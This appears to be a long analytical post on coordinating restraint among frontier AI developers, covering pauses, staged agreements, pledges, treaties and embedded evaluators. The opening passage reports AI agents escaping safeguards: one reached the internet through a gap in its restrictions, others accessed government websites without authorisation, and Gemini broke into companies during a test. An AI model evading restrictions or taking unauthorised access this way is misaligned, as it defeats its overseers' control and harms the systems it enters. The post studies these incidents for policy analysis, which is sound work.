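It paused again in September, halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. An internal model had got past security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi* adds that the agent had been working on a training task involving search, and exploited a gap in its restrictions to reach a public chatbot. Other agents had gained unauthorised access to government websites. At the end of November it was still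 unclear whether the pause had ended.

The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September comes closest to a victory for A's faction. OpenAI halted the rollout because its own researchers had raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. No rival had offered to hold anything back in exchange. But the researchers could point to the summer's accidents, which made the danger much harder for management to dismiss. Shelving a release also does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

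OpenAI's security failures explain the September pause better than Amodei's example does, although the pause began within weeks of his essay. A company that pauses because its agents have escaped would probably have paused whatever its competitors were doing, and it may resume once it has fixed the fault, even if they are still holding back. B's pause after an accident therefore gives A's faction no reason to expect B to pause when A does.

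On 18 September, six days after Hassabis praised the essay, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test in May. KTVU reports that the disclosure followed an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, so the newspaper had more to do with it than Anthropic did.

In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI presented the September pause as a unilateral sacrifice, saying that it had accepted a competitive disadvantage without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. That can be true even though an accident forced the decision, but a pause after an accident is weaker evidence of good intentions than one a company chooses when nothing has gone wrong.

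### Anthropic's November announcement

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had moved the start of its next pretraining run from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company said that nothing had gone wrong this time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. Alignment here means getting a model to behave as people intend. The main security worry was theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works.

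The company also said it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security projects and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It said it had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Moving staff is a more convincing sign of restraint than announcing a date, because engineers who are securing computers cannot also be making the next model more capable.

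Scripps News reports that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, though it kept updating its Mythos and Fable models. As an experiment, it adopted a 14-day wait between training any model that "advances the frontier" and using that model for research meant to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait of every frontier developer.

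Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date or would see the day training began. Anthropic had also kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, ten days after Amodei first called for pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November. The delay was already partly known, because Anthropic had told investors on 26 October that it had recently put off pretraining a new model for more than a month, and had listed this among the risks to its business.

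The filing is some evidence that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Even Tech Trenches believed it for that reason. Commenters on StanislavKrym's post gave other reasons for and against trusting the announcement. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished a round of pretraining and was moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it. A third thought Anthropic would not throw away its reputation for a small gain, but might do so if superintelligence were only months away, which is when the promise would matter most.

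In a note to the essay, Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic was continuing smaller-scale research, which would win back some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News. He said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated how much difference the steps would make. In his team's model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, an estimate he thinks is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept it up the whole time AI is taking over AI research, delaying full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. These figures come from a speculative model with wide uncertainty,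 and they measure only speed. Six weeks spent making a model harder to steal may be worth more than six weeks of slower progress.

Still, the estimate weakens the delay as a signal. Amodei called six weeks very substantial, but if continuing research recovers most of that time, Anthropic has protected its position along with its model, and a company only pretending to show restraint could do the same with little loss. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) was harsher about the 14-day wait. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement took off, making 84 days of waiting in all. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thought that slowing to 85 would have been a fairer comparison.

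Anthropic's share price is weak evidence of what the delay will cost the company. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, WPXI reports, which might suggest that investors didn't expect the delay to hurt the company badly. But Tech Trenches pointed out that MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, so index funds had to buy them.

### Did anyone follow in November?

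OpenAI responded within hours. Altman and Brockman published an essay proposing limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with proof of adequate safeguards required before a model passes each threshold. They wanted common standards so that companies that take more precautions would not fall behind. OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits. It cited the September pause as its own restraint and announced no new delay to match Anthropic's six weeks.

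The influence may also have run the other way, from OpenAI to Anthropic. Roger Dearnaley, a reader of StanislavKrym's post, observed that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it that autumn about as much as Anthropic was now slowing itself. Anthropic told investors of its delay a month after OpenAI had stopped training its most capable models. If Anthropic's managers expected OpenAI's pause to last, they could put off their own training run with less fear of falling behind. OpenAI's safety problems would then have given Anthropic some of the assurance of an outside guarantee, though nobody had offered one and Anthropic did not cite OpenAI's pause as a reason for its delay.

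In September, Sacks dared the companies to go first. By the end of November both had held something back, but he still called Amodei's proposed legislation regulatory capture. By then he was objecting to the burden on small companies, and Anthropic could not have answered that objection with a delay of any length.

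## Can restraint and guarantees be exchanged in stages?

Developer A and the others could divide restraint and guarantees into parts and exchange them a little at a time, instead of choosing which comes first. Nobody would then have much at risk at any point. A staged agreement is a series of such exchanges, each dependent on the one before.

The economist Thomas Schelling recommended small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) describes as a fundamental influence on game theory. He imagined two parties who would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did too. If one pays the full amount first, the other can keep its money, but if both pay in small instalments, each can test the other's good faith while risking little and stop as soon as the other does.

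### Ten small steps in place of one

Suppose a developer loses 10 by fully holding back and its rival gains 15. If A and B both hold back, each has a net gain of 5. But if A goes first, B gains 15 immediately and would only lose 10 by holding back in return. B therefore rushes and A loses 10, so A won't go first if it foresees this.

A and B could instead hold back at the same time, in ten rounds. In each round, a developer loses 1 by holding back and its rival gains 1.5. If B cheats, A stops after losing 1 rather than 10. If neither cheats, each still gains 5 overall.

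Nothing follows the tenth round, so B loses nothing by cheating in it, and A, who can work this out, cheats too. If both are going to cheat in the tenth round, neither has a reason to cooperate in the ninth. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the exchange never begins.

An exchange with no fixed end can continue without cheating if another round is likely enough. Let *p* be the chance, after each round, that there will be another, and suppose that each developer stops for good once the other cheats. A developer that keeps its word expects 0.5 + 0.5*p* + 0.5*p*² and so on, which adds up to 0.5/(1 − *p*). A developer that cheats gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards. Keeping its word is at least as good as cheating when 0.5/(1 − *p*) is at least 1.5, so when *p* is at least 2/3.

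Smaller steps do not lower this threshold. If each party gave up 10 and received 15 in every round, the threshold would still be 2/3. Small steps help because they turn one exchange into many and because a party that trusts the wrong partner loses less.

Slow detection raises the threshold for *p*. If A notices B's cheating one round late, B can collect 1.5 twice, and *p* has to be at least 82%. Monthly rounds would therefore make little sense if A needed three months to discover that B had resumed training.

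The order of moves matters much less than it did when 10 was at stake. Suppose A goes first in every round. B then has its 1.5 and must decide whether to give up 1 to keep the exchange going, which is worthwhile if *p* is at least 2/3, as before. A has no reason to cheat, because B would respond by holding nothing back. So A can settle the argument about who goes first by risking 1.

The chance of another round depends on everything that could end the exchange, such as a change of government, a bankruptcy or one developer's decisive lead. If A and B both believe that AI will soon automate AI research and decide the race, they can foresee the last round. They should therefore find it easier to start while the end still looks distant. But a distant end makes bargaining harder, because each side has more reason to hold out for better terms when it will have to live with them for a long time.

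### How large the first step should be

People often cooperate even when they know which round is the last. *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016) attributes this to the presence of principled people, who cooperate as long as they think the other person probably will. Less principled people then have a reason to imitate them for a while, to keep others cooperating.

In the experiment, anonymous pairs played two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player could keep some tokens or give the partner three times as many. In five sessions, a computer divided the total stake between the rounds. In three more, both players in each pair proposed a division and the computer picked one of the two proposals. Pairs earned most when between a third and two-fifths of the total was at stake in the first round. Players who could propose the division moved towards this one over time,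 and they earned more with it than players to whom the computer had assigned it.

If the stakes in the first round are too small, a player who plans to cheat in the second will still cooperate in the first, so that cooperation reveals little about what the player will do next. Kydd's theory of reassurance would also predict this. The right fraction of the stakes to put in the first round may be quite different for developers than for strangers playing twice for small sums.

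Watson (1999), in *Starting Small and Commitment*, studied long partnerships in which the partners doubt each other and choose together how much to put at stake. In the best arrangements, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at first. Untrustworthy partners also reveal themselves quickly, but only if the partners keep to their original plan. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, applied a strict test for renegotiation and found that partners still start small, but untrustworthy ones reveal themselves less quickly.

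A research summary on Grantome, a grants database, gives arms reduction and troop withdrawal treaties as examples of agreements that seldom begin with a huge step. It explains that a partner with nothing to gain from lasting cooperation may cheat early, while the stakes are low. But if B is patient and expects the stakes to rise every month, it can behave well until they are high enough to make cheating worthwhile. A should therefore be wary of a schedule that saves most of the restraint for the end, even if all the early steps go well.

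### Steps that nobody can divide or take back

The arithmetic assumes that developers can divide restraint into equal parts, but some of what they might exchange is easier to divide than the rest.

| Action | Can the parties divide it? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying training or a release | Yes, into weeks | Yes, but nobody gets the lost time back |
| Selling a model to chosen customers | Yes, customer by customer | Mostly, by cutting off access |
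| Admitting an outside evaluator | Yes, system by system | Only in part, because evaluators remember what they saw |
| Passing a law | In part, with duties that begin on different dates | Yes, but slowly |
| Publishing a model's weights | No | No, because anyone may have a copy |

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can run the model on their own computers and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot undo the release. Theft of the weights has much the same effect.

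Even if B promises not to publish its weights one month at a time, it can break the whole promise in a single month. Suppose that publishing in any round would win B enough users to be worth the full 15. B would then keep waiting only if 0.5/(1 − *p*) were at least 15, which requires *p* to be at least about 97%. Few agreements between competitors are that likely to last another month. The prospect of future rounds can discourage B from cheating on a few weeks of delay, but A would need something stronger, such as a large penalty, to stop B from publishing the weights.

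### Pledges that take effect together

A threshold pledge is a promise that takes effect only when enough others have made the same promise. Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman (1989) analysed a version in which a group tries to fund a project that benefits everybody, and contributors get their money back if the total falls short. Under their assumptions, the group raises the money whenever the project is worth its cost.

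The same idea works for a stoppage. Suppose one needs 50 engineers, is worth 3 to each of them and costs each participant 2. An engineer deciding whether to sign faces three possibilities:

- If fewer than 49 colleagues sign, the pledge never takes effect and her signature costs her nothing.
- If exactly 49 sign, her signature triggers the stoppage and she gains 1.
- If 50 or more sign, the stoppage happens without her, and she would save 2 by staying out.

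She should therefore sign unless she thinks the pledge will probably succeed without her. The organiser of a new campaign usually has more reason to worry that people who expect it to fail will not bother to sign. Alex Tabarrok (1998) suggested that, if the pledge falls short, the organiser pay a small bonus to everyone who signed, so that they gain even then.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would use a threshold pledge to organise a stoppage by researchers at several companies. Each would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least K months once at least N employees at every frontier developer had signed. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It leaves N and K to be set after a survey of what researchers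 would accept.

A website would check where each signatory worked and keep the names secret unless the pledge took effect. It would publish a running total for each company without naming the company. Researchers could then see when the pledge was close to taking effect and prepare for it, and the public would learn how many researchers were willing to risk their jobs. If hardly anybody signed, that would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself.

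Secrecy would matter a great deal, because nearly a quarter of the first signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", a much milder text, withheld their names. But according to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address. Researchers in the United States on H-1B work visas could also lose their right to stay if they lost their jobs and didn't find a new sponsor within 60 days. Researchers in China might attract the government's attention.

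Because every company must reach N, the staff least willing to sign can block everyone else. If nobody at Alibaba signs, staff at the other six companies keep working. Leaving out the Chinese companies would make a stoppage more likely, but it would remove some of the assurance that made people willing to sign. As a compromise, the organisers could call a short stoppage when the American companies reach N and a longer one when all seven do.

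One reader objected that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. He estimated that the developers he trusted least were two to five months behind the leader, so a year's pause would work only if xAI's staff joined. The proposer replied that the companies still seemed to need their researchers but agreed that this might not last. The following month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude was writing most of its code, which strengthens the objection.

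A threshold pledge is also better at starting a stoppage than at sustaining it. The pledge removes the danger of restraining alone, which was the obstacle in the earlier assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, each side would still prefer to rush after everyone had signed. Publishing the names when the pledge takes effect gives signatories a reputation to lose, which may be enough to persuade a researcher to stop work for a month. A company that expected to win the market by resuming early would need a stronger reason to keep its pledge.

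### Pausing when a model fails a test

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), proposed that a dangerous discovery, rather than a date or a number of signatures, should set off the restraint. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
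4. Developers analyse the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume the paused work only after reaching agreed safety thresholds.

A and B would not have to argue in advance about who stops first, because it would be the developer whose model fails. That developer would also have less reason to hide the failure than if it had to stop alone. But if B was behind and the rules required A to stop too, B might welcome a failure of its own model.

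The scheme comes in four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily, under public pressure. They could sign an agreement to pause. They could all hire the same auditor and promise to stop if any of their models failed its tests. Or the law could require both the tests and the pauses.

Public pressure works only against conduct the public can see, and a developer may have sold a dangerous model to a few clients under confidential contracts. An agreement between developers carries the antitrust risk described earlier, and the parties might quietly drop its penalties rather than defend them in court.

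Having a single auditor solves some of these problems, but it may not be the only one for long. Auditing is profitable, so other firms would offer the service, and a developer could choose the firm most willing to accept the developer's own opinion of its models. The auditors would also have to agree on when a failure at one client should stop work at another. They could end up competing to be lenient, and the race to cut corners would start again among the auditors. If an auditor ordered a pause, a client might sue it for lost profits. A law that appointed one auditor, or held them all to the same standard, would deal with much of this, but then the scheme would have to wait for the government to act.

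The third step depends on knowing which work is related. After the Hugging Face accident, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the accident had happened to it. Coordinated pausing would turn this advice into a rule, but someone would first have to decide whether A's agents were similar enough to OpenAI's for A to stop running them.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's plan of September 2026 begins with embedded evaluators at each frontier company. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate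 with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that the steps in his plan do not have to come strictly in order, and Anthropic took the first step regardless of what its rivals did. The plan is therefore not a staged agreement in the sense used here, since no step is offered in exchange for another. The advantage is that one blocked step does not hold up the rest. Amodei wanted companies to set voluntary standards while legislators worked on laws, because passing laws takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The disadvantage is that Anthropic cannot threaten to withhold its evaluators if nobody takes the second step.

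Admitting evaluators is a sensible first step, because they should shorten the time it takes to notice cheating and so make later promises easier to keep. But a company gives up much less by admitting evaluators than by slowing down, so its willingness to admit them is little evidence that it would also slow down. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Altman's and Musk's replies both stopped short of endorsing the whole plan.

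Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes the dangers worse but asked whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company that sets the schedule can choose steps that favor its own position. This is a good reason for someone else to negotiate the limits on progress in the second step, though it hardly counts against admitting evaluators.

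In November, Amodei described the third step as seeking coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. China would slow down without getting the chips, so it is unclear what it would receive in a staged exchange, apart from a lower risk of disaster. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. President Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Both governments did want something smaller, a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay.

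### A staged route to a treaty

A hotline would fit near the beginning of a much more ambitious plan. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans until somebody can build it safely. The institute considers this kind of AI a likely cause of human extinction. The researchers also sketched six stages by which the United States and China might reach such a treaty and go beyond it, but called this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation.

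| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Declare certain uses of AI off limits, promise not to be the first to use AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin research on verification |
| 2 | Set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on important systems, and give notice of major training runs |
| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used |
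| 4 | Put the treaty into force |
| 5 | Work with other countries on making superintelligence safe |
| 6 | Build it safely, using what they have learned |

Most of the restraint takes effect at once, in stage four. The draft treaty forbids any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, had already taken about four times as many. A government planning to cheat could go through the first three stages giving up little, learn a good deal about its rival, and leave when the limits came into force. The early stages would still help an honest government because they would build the means of detecting cheating.

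The plan for registering chips is staged more carefully, starting with the largest clusters because they could break the limit soonest. Scher and colleagues measure cluster size in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time it needs to reach the training limit | Deadline for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
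| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline falls at about the time an unregistered cluster could first finish a forbidden training run. A and B could set their own timetable in the same way. If B could train a dangerous new model in six weeks, A should want to check on B more often than every six weeks.

A country that wants to leave the treaty must give 12 months' notice. During that year it has to surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them unusable, so that it cannot benefit from membership and then race. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be hard to enforce. They also mention stronger measures that the draft does not adopt, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep approving them.

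Stage six brings back the problem of the last round. A country that believed superintelligence could soon be built safely, and that whoever built it first would rule the rest, would see little value in further cooperation. The draft responds to this danger by threatening sanctions first and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. It is doubtful that a nuclear power would believe such a threat.

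### Two agreements with North Korea

North Korea and the United States tried staged exchange twice, with very little trust on either side. Under the Agreed Framework, signed in October 1994, North Korea had a month to freeze its plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon, its plutonium extraction plant, and two larger reactors under construction. International inspectors would monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and arrange the construction of two reactors less suited to making bombs, with a target date of 2003.

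The two governments left the hardest concessions for later. North Korea had to allow full inspection of its past nuclear activities before it received the key parts of the new reactors, and it would finish dismantling the old plants only when the new ones were complete.

The plutonium freeze lasted eight years, longer than many people expected, but the American side fell behind on its commitments. Congress was reluctant to pay for the oil, some shipments came late, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002. This was close to what Putnam called involuntary defection, since the president who made the promise needed money from legislators who disliked it. Meanwhile, North Korea had been looking into enriched uranium, another route to a bomb, which inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. American officials confronted North Korea in October 2002 and said it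 had admitted to the programme, which it later denied. The oil shipments stopped that winter. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted the reactor.

In September 2005, after two years of talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea, North Korea promised to give up all its nuclear weapons and programmes. The six governments agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action", but not on which action came first. They agreed only to discuss a new reactor for North Korea "at an appropriate time". A day later North Korea announced that it would not disarm until it had the reactor, while the Americans insisted on disarmament first. The dispute worsened when an American move against a bank in Macau froze about $25 million of North Korean money. North Korea tested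 its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

The talks did better once the parties wrote down amounts and dates. In February 2007 North Korea agreed to shut down Yongbyon within 60 days for 50,000 tonnes of oil. It would then disable the site and declare all its nuclear programmes for aid worth up to another 950,000 tonnes. It missed the deadline because of the dispute over the bank, but it shut the reactor in July and blew up the cooling tower the following June. In October 2008 the United States took North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The exchange broke down that December because the parties could not agree how to check the declaration, including whether inspectors could take samples. North Korea expelled the inspectors again in April 2009 and tested a second weapon in May.

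Companies in one country should find an exchange easier than these governments did, because they are subject to the same courts. But if a regulator asks A to hold back now in return for a law in two years, the law, like the reactors, would be slow to arrive and depend on a legislature. A's faction would be wise to ask for something like the oil in the meantime, such as a temporary order that binds B for a few months at a time.

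The uranium example shows why it matters which activities the parties count. If A and B trade only delays in pretraining, B can move its effort into reinforcement learning or into AI systems that do research without breaking any promise. A also shouldn't put too much trust in dramatic gestures. North Korea demolished the cooling tower at Yongbyon, but in 2013 it restarted the reactor with a different cooling system.

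## Can third-party verification supply the missing trust?

In third-party verification, an independent body checks that the parties are keeping a promise. This is much easier for some promises than for others. A developer that promises restraint could continue work that nobody is checking, as North Korea did when it pursued uranium enrichment while inspectors monitored its plutonium facilities at Yongbyon.

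| What the developer promises | What a checker has to see | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Not to release a model to the public | Whether the public can use it | Easy, because anyone can look |
| To sell a model only to chosen customers | The contracts, and which version each customer gets | Moderate, because contracts may be confidential |
| To delay pretraining | The original schedule, and records of what the largest computing clusters are running | Hard without access to the company's systems |
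| To delay reinforcement learning | The same records, including those of smaller runs on existing models | Harder, because there are more runs to find |
| To limit internal use | What staff and their AI agents do with the model each day | Hardest |

B can't easily tell from outside whether A's data centre is training a model or serving customers, since both use a lot of power. An inspector who can read A's computing records can tell, if the records are complete. Internal use is harder to check, even for an inspector with that access. If A promises not to use a model to build its successor, A's engineers may still ask the model for help with a bug, and the inspector would have to read many logs to decide which requests broke the promise.

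### How likely does detection have to be?

A developer tempted to cheat has to weigh what it would gain against what it would lose if somebody caught it. Cheating doesn't pay when:

chance of detection × loss if caught > gain from cheating

Suppose B would gain 10 by secretly continuing to train. If caught, it would lose 25 through fines, lost customers and A's decision to resume training. To deter B, the chance of detection has to be above 40%. If B would lose only 12, the chance has to be above 83%, and if B would lose less than 10, even certain detection won't deter it.

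A weak check can be enough if the checker repeats it. An inspection with a 10% chance of catching B each month has a 41% chance of catching it within five months. Shorter violations are much harder to deter. If B cheats for only six weeks, it faces at most two inspections, with a combined 19% chance of catching it, and the loss would have to exceed 52 to deter it.

False alarms also make deterrence harder. If the check wrongly accuses an honest developer 5% of the time, honesty also has an expected loss of 1.25, and detection must be more than 45% likely to deter cheating. If detection is 45% likely and one developer in ten cheats, half of all accusations are false. A might hesitate to abandon an agreement on such weak evidence, and if B expects A to hesitate, B has less reason to fear being caught.

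An evaluator can make detection more likely, but somebody else usually has to impose the loss.

### Who the evaluators are and who pays them

Anthropic first chose the consulting company Accenture to provide the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised in September 2026. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that such evaluators can watch models being trained, follow the decisions behind them, speak directly to employees and verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments. That would cover most of what a rival would want someone to check.

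In October, Anthropic said it had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it was also working with SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with METR and three other research organisations, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

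Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The day the companies announced the evaluation partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes an evaluator independent. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings. Accenture seems to fail the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025.

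METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies for its work, though they give it free access to their models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Even so, David Sacks has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR's record is some evidence that it is independent. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

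AI evaluators still lack the independence and guaranteed access of the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has long stationed examiners at the largest national banks. The banks pay fees to the agency but can't choose or remove the examiners, who have a legal right to see the books. AI evaluators have only what the developer agrees to give them. In many cases OpenAI can approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Some of the agreements last only weeks or months, so OpenAI can drop an assessor it dislikes by declining to renew them.

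Legal powers are not always enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open warnings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review found that the supervisors had seen problems but had not acted forcefully enough to make the bank fix them.

### Access like an employee's

In October 2026, METR described its ideal access for studying unreleased models. Mother Jones reports that METR wanted to see the code and use the infrastructure much as an employee studying similar questions would. The OpenAI agreements that thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* are narrower.

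| Assessor | What it studies at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two published reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about models that are only for internal use |
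| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assignment was less extensive than METR had proposed. OpenAI also controls much of what assessors can learn from its staff. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, noted that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages. Without access to those messages, assessors may never learn what questions to ask.

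Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are useful because readers can at least learn that something is missing.

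OpenAI replied to its critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The access may be deep by the usual standards of outside testing, but it is less than Altman promised in September.

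Assessors may also find staff reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed Balesni's account. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If he is right, the dismissals may have limited what evaluators can learn, whatever the reason for them.

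Verification also takes more people than the evaluators have. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face accident, and they spent only six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than human researchers'.

None of OpenAI's four assessors is assigned to check whether the company has slowed down, and thezvi noted that none checks whether it follows its own safety commitments either. A's faction might therefore learn a lot about whether OpenAI's models misbehave but nothing about whether its September pause is still in force.

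### METR's study of Anthropic's speed

METR has, however, measured the pace of development inside Anthropic. It worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its findings on 5 November. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for carrying out its safety policy, said the study had begun well before the company promised embedded evaluators and was separate from that promise.

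thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists what METR could see. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and of improvements in training methods, the amount of code its staff produced, and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld information.

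METR's main calculation used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all the evidence together, METR judged that models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

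The researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. They attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research, though they considered this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Human researchers still directed the work and used the models mainly as assistants. In informal polls, staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

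Outsiders would probably have underestimated the acceleration. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic had finished training three internal models between July and October. METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration before the study, so the access seems to have changed the team's view.

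Readers cannot check most of the evidence themselves. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and to say whether its findings depended on that material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

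McCandlish accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. This is a good reason to withhold the methods from rivals, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic should decide what to withhold. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full report without publishing it.

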